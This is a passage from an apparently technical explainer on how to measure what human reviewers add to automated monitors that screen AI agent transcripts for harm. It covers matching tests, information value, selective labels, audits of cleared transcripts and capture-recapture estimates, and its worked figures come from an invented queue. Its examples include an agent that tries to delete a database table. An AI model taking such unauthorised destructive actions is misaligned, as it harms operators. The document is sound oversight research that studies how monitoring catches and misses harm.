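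ExpertTest gave a much clearer result than the accuracy figures. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions left their record unchanged in 956 pairs, worsened it in 42 and improved it in 2. The reported p-value is below 0.001, about the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can give. If each of the 44 swaps that changed the record had been equally likely to worsen or improve it, a split at least this favourable to the physicians would occur only about once in 18 billion tries. With 100 pairs, 5 swaps worsened the record and 1 improved it, as in the example above, and the p-value was 0.061.

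So physicians who were less accurate than the best threshold still had information that no algorithm could get from the nine inputs. The paper mentions blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. The team also matched patients on the score alone, which tests only whether physicians improve on that score. The result was similar, with 36 swaps making the record worse and 3 making it better.

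The claim is limited to those nine inputs. An algorithm that also received the medication list could learn about blood thinners. The score also sorts haemoglobin and other measurements into bands, so a physician who reads the exact values has more information than the score uses. The team checked whether this mattered by matching patients on the unrounded values. No two patients matched exactly, but in 1,000 close pairs the split was still 36 to 6, so rounding probably doesn't explain the finding.

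A harder problem is that the decision to admit may have affected the recorded outcome. An admitted patient can have an urgent procedure on the ward, whereas the study would count a discharged patient's bleeding only if the patient died or came back to the same hospital system. This is close to the problem of selective labels, where researchers know the truth only for cases that someone chose to examine. The paper points out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure. That reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the specialist can't perform the procedure on a patient who has been sent home.

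### When the expert's action changes the outcome

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to a setting where experts are supposed to change outcomes. Advisors at Georgia State University used software that predicted academic risk to help them in meetings with students. They logged which of 20 actions they took, such as recommending a schedule or warning about slow progress towards a degree. The researchers tested whether advisors chose these actions using information that an algorithm lacked.

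They call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, the advisor chose it because of information outside the algorithm's data, and the circumstances the advisor noticed make it help more. They then prove that data on inputs, actions and outcomes alone can never establish that all three conditions hold, because different causal arrangements can produce identical data. If actions and outcomes are still related after matching, then the action affects the outcome, the advisor responds to unrecorded information, or both. Expertly targeted action will produce such a relation unless two effects cancel exactly. Barring that case, a positive test is necessary for this kind of expertise but not sufficient.

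Good advisors can also look harmful in such data, because if they notice which students are in trouble and help them, their help will be associated with poor grades. Schechtman and colleagues therefore tested for both positive and negative associations, using data on 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five of the 20 kinds of action were significantly associated with grades or with returning the next term, three of them with worse outcomes. These five kinds made up 5,615 of the advisors' 8,385 actions, so the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the actions may have been expertly targeted.

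This evidence is much weaker than the bleeding study's. After correction for multiple tests, all five p-values lie between 0.04 and 0.05. The paired students didn't match exactly, and they were matched only on what the university knew at enrolment and the current semester. An advisor who looked up last term's grades could therefore appear to know something that no algorithm could learn. The test may also have missed what advisors knew when an action was rare, because most pairs then contain two students who didn't receive it, and swapping them changes nothing.

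The advisors' notes help explain the associations. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the advisor planned a schedule with classrooms close together. The advisor was using private knowledge, which no monitor could have learned from the same data. But the most common reason advisors gave for telling students to book an appointment was low engagement, such as missed appointments, which software could record. Students whose advisors recommended a schedule were more likely to return, but students who ask about next term's classes probably intend to return anyway.

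Operators who score reviewers by the damage that follows would have the same problem. A reviewer who stops an agent from deleting a database table prevents the damage, so the correct decision looks like a false alarm. Operators can avoid this by scoring the reviewer against what the agent tried to do.

### Cases that the available models cannot tell apart

Exact matching quickly leaves too few cases to compare. A random four-fifths of the bleeding patients had 669 different combinations of values for the nine inputs, and most combinations had only a handful of patients. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes matching on all inputs and matching on one score as two extremes. Matching on one score leaves plenty of data to test a claim, but the claim is weaker than one from full matching because it covers only that score.

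Their compromise is to choose a class of models, for instance all those that an operator could realistically use, and to group together the cases that no model in the class can tell apart. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give the definition. A group is indistinguishable, up to a tolerance α, if for every model f in the class

|Cov(f(inputs), outcome)| ≤ α within the group

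Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Within such a group, every model's prediction is nearly useless, although the groups themselves can differ greatly in risk. The analyst then checks whether the expert's judgement still varies with the outcome inside each group. If it does, even a simple straight-line prediction from that judgement improves on the models:

error using the expert + 4 × Cov(judgement, outcome)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α

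Both errors are mean squared errors within the group. The 4 is there because a judgement between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

For models that give yes/no answers, another test checks whether the class could replace the expert. If some model in the class accounted for everything the expert's judgement reveals about the outcome in each group, the covariance between judgement and outcome could not exceed √(α/2). A larger covariance proves that no model in the class can do this.

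This proof is hard to obtain at low base rates. Suppose the monitor's flag divides the invented queue into two groups. The covariance between the reviewer's verdict and harm is 0.057 among flagged transcripts and 0.001 among cleared ones. To prove that a class of monitors can't replace the reviewer, the analyst needs α below 0.0066 in the flagged group and below about 0.000002 in the cleared group. It will therefore be much easier to show that the reviewer knows something extra about the monitor's flags than about its misses.

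Alur, Laine and colleagues applied the method to the bleeding patients, using shallow decision trees as the class of models, which reduced the hundreds of combinations to seven groups. In 724 patients held back for testing, physicians' decisions still tracked outcomes within the groups, except the highest-risk one, where they admitted everyone. But adding those decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in that sample. So there can be strong evidence that an expert knows something extra even when adding the expert's decisions improves average predictions little.

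The extra information was also unevenly spread. A rule that consulted the physician in only one of the seven groups, and decided automatically for the other 86% of patients, cut the false alarm rate from 77% to 54%. It caught 97.4% of the patients who needed admission, below the 99% that guidelines recommend.

### Private context or a better reading

An expert can add to a class of models by having private context, meaning facts about the case that are missing from the inputs, or by interpreting the same inputs better than any model in the class. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) treats differing information as one potential source of complementary strengths. If the expert's advantage is private context, an operator may be able to close the gap by writing that context down and giving it to the monitor, but if the advantage is better interpretation, the operator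 needs a better monitor.

With exact matches on the full input, ExpertTest can detect only private context, meaning information the reviewer has from outside the transcript. A reviewer who can tell which of two identical transcripts is harmful must be using such information, because the transcripts themselves don't differ. Tests that match on a score, or on a limited class of models, respond both to private context and to how the reviewer interprets the transcript.

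In a chest X-ray study in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, radiologists drew information from the images that the algorithms' verdicts lacked. Three radiologists and eight algorithms examined the same 500 images for a collapsed lung, and the radiologists had no other information about the patients. All eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 of the images (29.6%). Their verdicts therefore could not separate real collapses from false alarms within this group, but the radiologists' verdicts still correlated with whether the lung had collapsed.

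The radiologists' error rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. This radiologist was therefore right about 107 patients and the algorithms about 106, so replacing the algorithms with this radiologist would have gained almost nothing. The radiologist's verdicts were still informative, since 79% of the patients flagged had the condition, compared with 49% of those cleared.

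This result has two limitations. The true answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share would look like accuracy. The comparison also used the algorithms' yes/no answers rather than graded scores, which might have separated some of the 148.

In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape room and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The models received only 33 features from each photograph, such as the number of people and the spread of their ages. The best group of people was right 67.3% of the time and the best model 72.2%, but people's guesses helped to predict success among photographs that the model rated alike. People may have seen something that the 33 features left out. A reviewer who reads a full transcript could likewise see something that is missing from the summary a monitor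 scores.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters and models judged largely the same material, so when people corrected a model, it is more likely that they read the material differently than that they had context the model lacked. Always choosing the correct judgment when people and one model (Sonnet or Gemini) disagreed would give an accuracy of 78.1% to 79.1% on held-out items, compared with 74.9% for doing the same with the two models. People corrected the model relatively often on items about deceptive AI, while on bias and fairness the model was more often right where people were wrong. These accuracies are upper limits that include lucky guesses, and the team deliberately chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the results don't show how often a person would correct a monitor in ordinary use.

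### What the test can do with AI transcripts

Transcripts of AI agents at work are hard to match because they are long and rarely alike. An analyst could represent each one's content as several hundred numbers and pair the nearest, but close matches are extremely hard to find with that many inputs. The formula in *Auditing for Human Expertise* implies that, with nine inputs, guaranteeing matches twice as close takes about 2⁹ = 512 times as many cases. With several hundred inputs, nobody could collect enough. Even close matches can mislead, because a one-word difference in the user's instructions may determine whether a deletion was authorised.

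Other tests of conditional independence handle many inputs better, but all of them need assumptions, because Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that no such test can work in full generality. ExpertTest assumes that experts judge nearly identical cases in nearly the same way, which is doubtful when a single word can change the judgment.

ExpertTest has a more basic problem when the monitor is a language model that reads the whole transcript. If the reviewer reads the same transcript and knows nothing else about the case, the null hypothesis must be true. The reviewer's verdict then depends only on the text, general knowledge and chance, and none of these can distinguish two cases with identical transcripts. Even a perfect version of ExpertTest would not reject the null hypothesis, even if the reviewer understood the text far better than any existing monitor.

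The test of all inputs is therefore useful mainly when reviewers have context of their own. A reviewer may know that the security team scheduled an exercise that morning, or that a colleague asked for the deletion in person. To examine this more directly, an operator can have one group of reviewers judge with such context and another without it, and give the monitor the same facts in writing. If the monitor then matches the reviewers, the reviewers were contributing facts, and the operator can decide whether software could collect those facts instead. Often software couldn't collect them all. The college advisors gave such varied reasons for their actions that a few more database fields would have captured only some of them.

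To test whether the reviewer reads the transcripts better than the monitors do, the operator can use the X-ray method. The analyst runs every monitor the operator could afford, groups the transcripts on which the monitors all agree, and checks whether the reviewer's verdicts still track harm within each group. The analyst has to repeat this when a better monitor appears.

A negative result from any of these tests may only mean there was too little data. In simulations where every pair contained one case of each outcome, ExpertTest with 150 pairs had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right in about 60% of them. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right in more than 75% for the same chance of detection. Real pairs are much less informative when harm is rare. If an analyst paired all 10,000 transcripts in the invented queue, matching only on the monitor's flag, about 89 of the 5,000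 pairs would contain exactly one harmful transcript. Assuming independent errors, a swap would make the reviewer's record worse in about 44 pairs and better in about 1, which is very strong evidence that the reviewer adds something to the flag. In a study of 500 transcripts, a swap would change the reviewer's record in only about two pairs. One shuffle in four leaves both of them unchanged, so even a reviewer who was right both times could not produce a significant result.

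## How much is the reviewer's extra information worth?

A reviewer who passes every test for added information is still worth nothing to the operator unless that information changes a decision. Suppose an operator investigates every transcript with more than a 5% chance of harm. If a reviewer's judgement improves the estimate by raising it from 40% to 70%, the operator investigates just as they would have without it. Voting can also cancel a reviewer's influence. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) describes an AI-assisted bookkeeping system that decides labels by majority vote, where removing one reviewer rarely changes the result.

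### Payoffs and an ideal decision-maker

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman measure information by how much the best possible decision-maker could gain from it. Their decision problems have three parts: a state the decision-maker doesn't know, a set of possible decisions, and a payoff for each combination of state and decision. In their example, the state is whether it will rain and the decision is whether to take an umbrella. The payoff is −100 for getting wet, −50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and 0 for a correct choice.

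The ideal decision-maker knows how often each combination of signals and states occurs. They use the available signals to work out the chance of each state, then pick the decision with the best expected payoff. With the umbrella payoffs, they take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third, so a forecast that raises the chance from 50% to 90% is worth nothing.

Write R(signals) for the ideal decision-maker's average payoff with a given set of signals. The reviewer's complementary information value is then

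R(monitor and reviewer) − R(monitor)

This value is never negative. It equals the 0.0131 bits per transcript calculated earlier when the decision is to state a probability and the payoff is log loss.

### Putting prices on the queue

Suppose that each investigation in the invented queue costs 1 and always prevents the harm, and that the reviewer's time is free. If a missed harmful transcript costs 100, investigating pays whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If it costs 10, the chance must be above 10%. With independent errors, the best decisions are:

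| Monitor | Reviewer | Transcripts | Chance of harm | Missed harm costs 100 | Missed harm costs 15 | Missed harm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 50 | 80% | Investigate | Investigate | Investigate |
| Flags | Clears | 525 | 7.6% | Investigate | Investigate | Leave |
| Clears | Flags | 198 | 5.0% | Investigate | Leave | Leave |
| Clears | Clears | 9,227 | 0.11% | Leave | Leave | Leave |
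| **Saved by the reviewer** | | | | **802** | **0** | **125** |

Without the reviewer, the operator has only the monitor's result to go on. The chance of harm is 14% for transcripts the monitor flagged and 0.21% for those it cleared, so the operator investigates the 575 flagged transcripts at all three prices.

When a missed harm costs 100, using the monitor alone has a total cost of 2,575: 575 for investigations and 2,000 for the 20 misses. The reviewer's flags lead to 198 more investigations, which find 10 of the 20 missed harms and reduce the total to 1,773. All of the 802 saved comes from finding these extra harms. The reviewer also clears 525 of the monitor's flags, but each of these still has a 7.6% chance of harm, which is high enough to justify investigating it anyway.

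When a missed harm costs 10, the saving comes entirely from alarms the reviewer clears. The operator skips the 525 investigations, which saves 525 but lets through 40 harmful transcripts at a cost of 400, for a net saving of 125. The reviewer's own flags no longer affect what the operator investigates, because a 5% chance of harm is now too low to justify an investigation.

The reviewer changes no decisions at a price of 15, or at any other price between about 13 and 20, even though the reviewer still removes 131 bits of uncertainty. Above about 923, the reviewer's information is again worth nothing, because the operator should then investigate every transcript.

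These zeros arise partly because the table reduces the monitor's output to a flag. If the operator uses the full scores, and the scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, some transcripts will always be close enough to the borderline for the reviewer's verdict to change the operator's decision. At a price of 15, the reviewer then saves about 187 instead of nothing. At a price of 100, the saving falls from 802 to about 536, because the operator could have found some of the same cases by lowering the monitor's threshold.

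### Estimating the value from records

Nobody knows the true probabilities in a real queue, so Guo's team estimate them from past cases. In the oversight setting, their algorithm works like this:

1. Fit one model that predicts harm from the monitor's output, and another that also uses the reviewer's judgement.
2. For each transcript, find the decision with the best expected payoff according to each model.
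3. Score both decisions against what was true.
4. Average the difference in payoff over all the transcripts.

The reviewer's judgement can be a verdict or a written report, as long as the second model can take it as input. As in the basic recipe, each prediction should come from a model fitted on other transcripts, for example by cross-validation, which holds out a different set of transcripts each time.

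Both models also need to be well calibrated, so that about 5% of the transcripts given a 5% chance of harm really are harmful. Guo's team prove that poor calibration in the second model can lower the estimated value by at most

2 × range of payoffs × average calibration error

This guarantee is weak when harms are rare and expensive. If a missed harm costs 100, the possible error stays below the reviewer's estimated value of 802 only if the predicted chances are off by less than 0.04 percentage points on average. The bound also limits only how much the reviewer's value can be underestimated. Poor calibration in the monitor-only model can still inflate that value, just as it can inflate an improvement in log loss.

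The choice of model also affects the estimate in practice. On one set of chest X-rays, the team estimated the information value of the images with three standard kinds of model and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108.

### What 15% means in the deepfake study

The team applied the method to an experiment in which 5,524 people recruited online judged whether videos were deepfakes. Each participant gave a probability as a percentage, saw a computer vision model's prediction, and could then revise the answer. The team scored answers with a form of the Brier score, 1 minus the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth. They defined the total available information as everything an ideal decision-maker could learn from the model's predictions, people's answers before and after seeing them, and seven hand-labelled features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

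The model's predictions carried about 65% of the total information value. People's unaided answers carried about 15%, and the answers they revised with the predictions on screen carried about 30%, so more than half of the predictions' value was missing from the revised answers. An operator who stores only the reviewer's final verdict could lose much of the monitor's information in the same way.

The 15% is the value of the human answers alone. An operator who already has a monitor needs to know how much those answers add to the model's predictions, and the paper doesn't report that figure. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) earlier gave the right formula and analysed the same experiment, but it doesn't report the figure either. The published shares imply only that it is between 0% and 35% of the total, since the model already accounts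 for 65%.

The value alone can be far too high or far too low as a guide to the value added. The invented reviewer shows both errors, depending on the payoff. The shares below are of the total value of the monitor's and reviewer's flags together:

| Payoff | Monitor alone | Reviewer alone | Reviewer added to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation costs 1, missed harm costs 100 | 90% | 58% | 10% |
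| Brier score | 29% | 27% | 71% |

Under the first payoff, most of what the reviewer finds adds little because the monitor has already found it. The Brier score rewards confident, correct probabilities. Neither flag alone gives much confidence, but the probability of harm rises to 80% when both the monitor and the reviewer raise a flag.

People do seem to have added something in the deepfake experiment. The original study, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), found that people and the model were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Guo's team found that knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's answers more than the model's. Knowing whether a person with dark skin appeared would have improved the model's predictions more, which suggests that people's answers already reflected it. The team caution against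 a causal or demographic reading of that label. Still, the method counts any cue that happens to predict the truth in the data as useful, even one that an operator would not want a reviewer to use.

### Radiologists and image models

The chest X-ray analysis did test both what models add to radiologists' reports and what the reports add to models. Guo's team fine-tuned five image models to detect cardiac dysfunction, with blood tests as the criterion, and compared them with radiologists' written reports on 12,229 test images. Every model captured at least 20% of the total information value that the reports had missed, and the reports also added value to every model.

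The second result is the kind of evidence an oversight study needs, although the team don't quantify it. They used software to reduce each report to positive, negative or uncertain, so the analysis probably understates how much information the radiologists' reports contained. The analysis also can't show whether the radiologists read the images differently or knew something else about the patients.

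### Redundancy and double counting

Amin and colleagues use the same subtraction in their Bayesian framework and call the result marginal value. They show that already having one signal can multiply the value of a second by any factor from zero upwards. For example, suppose 0.1% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate. If their errors are independent, one positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease and two mean an 83.1% chance. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, each signal has value only when combined with the other. But if the AI only summarises evidence that the doctor has already used, it adds almost nothing.

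For the cases in between, they assume that each side averages a set of small, equally reliable clues. The overlap is the share of the adviser's clues that the other side already has. Suppose a monitor and a reviewer are equally good and share two-thirds of their clues. A third of the reviewer's clues are new, but by the model's formula the reviewer adds only a fifth as much precision as the monitor provides. The rest is lost because the decision-maker sees only the reviewer's overall judgement and can't separate the new clues from the old ones. This is another reason to record a reviewer's individual observations.

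Real people may make matters worse through correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose the reviewer in the queue flags only transcripts that the monitor has also flagged. Both then flag 50 harmful and 198 harmless transcripts, so a transcript with two flags has a 20% chance of being harmful. Someone who assumed that their errors were independent would estimate the chance at 80%. If that person suspends every customer whose transcript has two flags, about four out of five suspensions will be mistakes.

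In the Amin model, people who make this error always benefit from advice if less than half of it overlaps with what they know. With more overlap, weak advice makes their decisions worse. For instance, if the overlap is two-thirds and a person's own evidence is as precise as their prior knowledge, an AI adviser helps only if its precision is at least two-thirds of the person's. If its precision exceeds about 1.1 times the person's, the AI does better alone. These thresholds are illustrative, since they come from a simple model with bell-shaped errors.

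Experiments provide evidence of this error. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose patients with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment on AI recommendations, in which people also gave the AI too little weight compared with their own first assessment.

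Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history improved their diagnoses, so they could use context that the AI lacked. They had difficulty combining that context with the AI's prediction. An operator could avoid this problem by collecting the reviewer's judgement before showing them the monitor's output, then using a fitted model to combine the two. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may report their beliefs strategically if they know that a system will combine those beliefs with its own predictions.

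### Checking every payoff at once

Operators may disagree about how bad a missed harm is, so Guo's team include a check that covers all possible payoffs. When the truth is yes or no, every decision problem is equivalent to some proper scoring rule, a payoff that makes it best to state one's true belief. Every such rule is a weighted mixture of V-shaped ones. Each V-shaped rule represents a choice between two actions, and the point of the V is the probability at which the better action changes. In the queue, that probability is the chance of harm at which an investigation becomes worthwhile.

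The analyst calculates the complementary value at each switching point. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every switching point, it is worth at least as much under any payoffs, and statisticians call it Blackwell more informative. In the X-ray study, one of the five models, a VisionTransformer, had a higher complementary value than the other four at every switching point tested.

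Reviewers may not have such a clear order. Take the first and last reviewers from the overlap table in the opening section, and let their false alarms be independent of the monitor's:

| Reviewer | Saved when a missed harm costs 100 | Saved when a missed harm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches only what the monitor also catches | 0 | 215 |
| Catches everything the monitor missed | 1,792 | 35 |

An operator choosing between these two has to decide how bad a missed harm is. The grid of switching points also needs to be chosen carefully when harms are rare. Guo's team used steps of one percentage point, but if a missed harm is worse than 100 investigations, the relevant switching point is below 1%.

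### An upper bound that is hard to estimate

Complementary value is the most that anyone could gain from the recorded signals, and people may gain much less. Guo's team gave each of 421 people one of two equally accurate AI models to help them estimate house prices. The first model had 1.8 times the complementary value of the second, measured by squared error. Averaged over all versions of the experiment, the first reduced people's percentage error by 6.2 points and the second by 6.0, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The first did clearly better only when an explanation highlighted the features where the AI could add information.

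The upper bound covers only the information the analyst recorded, and the reviewer may know much more. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) adds that if human decisions improve the ideal payoff even when the decision-maker has all the AI's inputs, the bound must include those decisions.

The ideal decision-maker also knows how reliable each signal is, which operators often don't. An operator can count how often the monitor and reviewer agree, but needs labelled cases to find out which of them is right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies this problem for a person receiving AI advice of uncertain quality. If the person's errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI is at least somewhat informative, some way of using the advice is guaranteed to help. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires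 a better AI or a less accurate person. On one set of forecasting questions, the human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96, and cautiously combining the two forecasts gave no measurable improvement over a recalibrated human forecast.

Rare harms make the reviewer's value hard to estimate even with perfect labels. When a missed harm counts as a loss of 100, the reviewer reduces the total loss by 802, but that figure depends on just 10 harmful transcripts in a queue of 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one of them on average. About 35% of such samples would contain none, which would make the reviewer look worthless, and a sample with two would suggest a reduction of about 1,800 per 10,000 transcripts.

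The analyst can compare two given rules without labelling every transcript. The rule of investigating a flag from either source and the rule of following the monitor alone differ only on the 198 transcripts that the reviewer flagged and the monitor cleared, so labelling those is enough. The estimated saving would still vary by chance by about 300 from one queue of 10,000 to the next, so a precise estimate would need several queues.

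## How can a study know the right answer, including for cases the monitor missed?

Every measure so far depends on knowing which transcripts are really harmful. Operators seldom know this, because people usually examine only what a monitor has flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's published figures, which show that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million. If the monitors miss a harmful transcript and nobody complains, the harm is never recorded.

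This is the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, such records answer a different question from the one the analyst has:

wanted: P(harm | transcript)

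recorded: P(harm | transcript, someone chose to examine it)

Suppose investigators establish the truth about only the transcripts that the monitor flags in the invented queue. They find 80 harmful transcripts, all flagged by the monitor, so its catch rate appears to be 100% and the reviewer appears to add no catches. If the investigators also examine everything the reviewer flags, and the monitor and reviewer make independent errors, they find 90. The monitor's catch rate now appears to be 89% and the reviewer's 56%, when the true figures are 80% and 50%. The reviewer also appears to catch every harmful transcript that the monitor misses, because the investigators know only about the misses that the reviewer caught.

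Some comparisons are still valid, so the investigators can decide whether the reviewer is worth having as a second check, but they can't tell how much harm still gets through.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the patients without biopsies have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan catches 57% of all cancers.

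The bias can even reverse a relationship. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive heart examination. The models predicted fairly well which of these patients would need a stent or bypass, with ROC areas of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the same models predicted serious heart problems in the next 30 days worse than chance, with areas of 0.38 to 0.48. Doctors who order the examination despite a normal ECG usually have some other reason to worry, so among examined patients a normal ECG can go with disease. The two groups' different outcome measures probably don't fully explain the reversal, since models trained on conditions that show clearly on an ECG still reached about 0.7. A monitor retrained on reviewed transcripts could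 learn a similar false relationship if reviewers open innocent-looking transcripts only after a complaint.

Random assignment helps with some of these comparisons. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a method that compares people working with and without AI assistance. If cases are assigned to the two groups at random, both groups get about the same number of harmful cases. A group that catches ten fewer has therefore missed about ten more, even if nobody knows the total. The method gives only a range when it compares people's decisions with those of an AI that has never made live decisions. In D'Amour's example of a lender, the range depends on how many applicants the AI would have accepted but the loan officers refused, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

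### Auditing what the monitor cleared

The most direct remedy is to examine a random sample of the cleared transcripts. In the queue, 20 of the 9,425 cleared transcripts are harmful, so a sample of 500 contains one harmful transcript on average and none about a third of the time.

An audit that finds no harmful transcripts still limits how many the monitor could have missed. If a share p of the cleared transcripts is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 500 transcripts audited, the 95% upper limit is 0.6%, or about 57 of the 9,425 cleared transcripts, so the monitor's catch rate could be anywhere from 58% to 100%.

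*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before relying on a finding of zero. An auditor who recognises only half of the harmful transcripts they read is more likely to find none, so the upper limit doubles to about 113.

Even when an audit finds harmful transcripts, the estimate depends on very few cases. Each one found in the sample of 500 represents about 19 in the cleared group, so the monitor's estimated catch rate is 81% if the audit finds one and 68% if it finds two. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected catch rate of 100%, which would have fallen to 70% if a single woman with a negative test had turned out to have the disease. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations of 5,000 patients, with disease status known for 10%, the corrected ROC area was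 about as uncertain as in a study of 100 with every patient's status known.

An operator can get more from the same number of audits by choosing high-scoring transcripts more often. The analyst then weights each harmful transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated harmful transcripts = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection), over the harmful ones found

If an audit had a 10% chance of including a transcript, that transcript counts as ten. This corrects for uneven sampling as long as every transcript had some chance of selection. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when people have chosen the cases, an exact estimate requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for their choices and that every kind of case had some chance of being chosen. In an audit, the operator sets the chances and can make sure both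 assumptions hold.

If the scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, the 1,000 highest-scoring cleared transcripts contain about 13 of the 20 harmful ones. The operator could divide 500 audits in several ways:

| Audits among the top 1,000 | Audits among the other 8,425 | Harmful transcripts found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 (plain random sample) | 447 | 1.1 | 19 |
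| 150 | 350 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 450 | 50 | 5.7 | 35 |

The operator finds the most harm with the last row but gets the worst estimate of how much the monitor misses. With only 50 audits among the low-scoring transcripts, the operator will nearly always fail to sample any of the 7 harmful ones there, and if an audit does find one, it counts as about 169 in the estimate. An operator would therefore choose the last row to stop harm but the second row to estimate how much the monitor misses.

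*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops a general version that uses a model to help choose cases and keeps the confidence intervals valid however bad the model is. If the chance of an audit rises smoothly with the square root of the predicted chance of harm, the typical error in the queue falls to about 13. A plain random sample would need about 1,040 audits to match that.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

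Another way to stretch a small number of expert labels is to have a model label every transcript and use the experts to measure the model's errors. This is prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which for the share of harmful transcripts is

estimate = λ × (average machine label on the transcripts without expert labels) + average of (expert label − λ × machine label) on the transcripts with them

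The second term corrects the first. If the model flags too much, the expert labels will be lower on average by the same amount, and the errors cancel. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the model is biased, provided the experts labelled a random sample. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), when the machine labels were treated as true without this correction, the confidence interval missed the real value.

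The multiplier λ sets how much weight the machine labels get, and this weight matters a lot when harm is rare. Suppose experts label 1,000 random transcripts from the queue. Using only their labels, they estimate that the queue contains 100 harmful transcripts, with a typical error of 30. Adding the monitor's flags with λ = 1 raises the typical error to about 74, because the monitor's 495 false alarms add more noise than its 80 catches remove. The best λ, about 0.12, reduces the error only to 28. A much better model, with 90 catches and 10 false alarms, would reduce it to 13.

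Prediction-powered inference saves expert labels only when the model is already good at the task. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that when the predictions are uninformative, a study needs as many labels as an ordinary one. The monitor's own flags are no help within the cleared group, because it flagged none of those transcripts, so the analyst would have to use the monitor's scores or a second model.

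### Estimating what both missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. This method, capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of harmful transcripts. The monitor is the first catch and the reviewer the second:

estimated total = monitor's catches × reviewer's catches ÷ catches in common

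Suppose there are 100 cases, of which the monitor catches 80 and the reviewer catches 50. If their errors are independent, both catch 40 of the same cases, and the estimated total is 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100, which is correct. AISI used the overlap to estimate the monitor's catch rate. In this example, the monitor caught 40 of the reviewer's 50 cases, or 80%, so the estimated total is again 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100.

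If all 50 of the reviewer's catches are among the monitor's, the estimate falls to 80, and the analyst would conclude that nothing got through, although both missed the same 20 transcripts. If the reviewer instead catches all 20 of the monitor's misses, leaving 30 catches in common, the estimate rises to 133. The analyst can't tell from the counts which of the three estimates to trust, because the formula assumes that the monitor and reviewer catch harm independently, and testing that assumption requires knowing what both missed.

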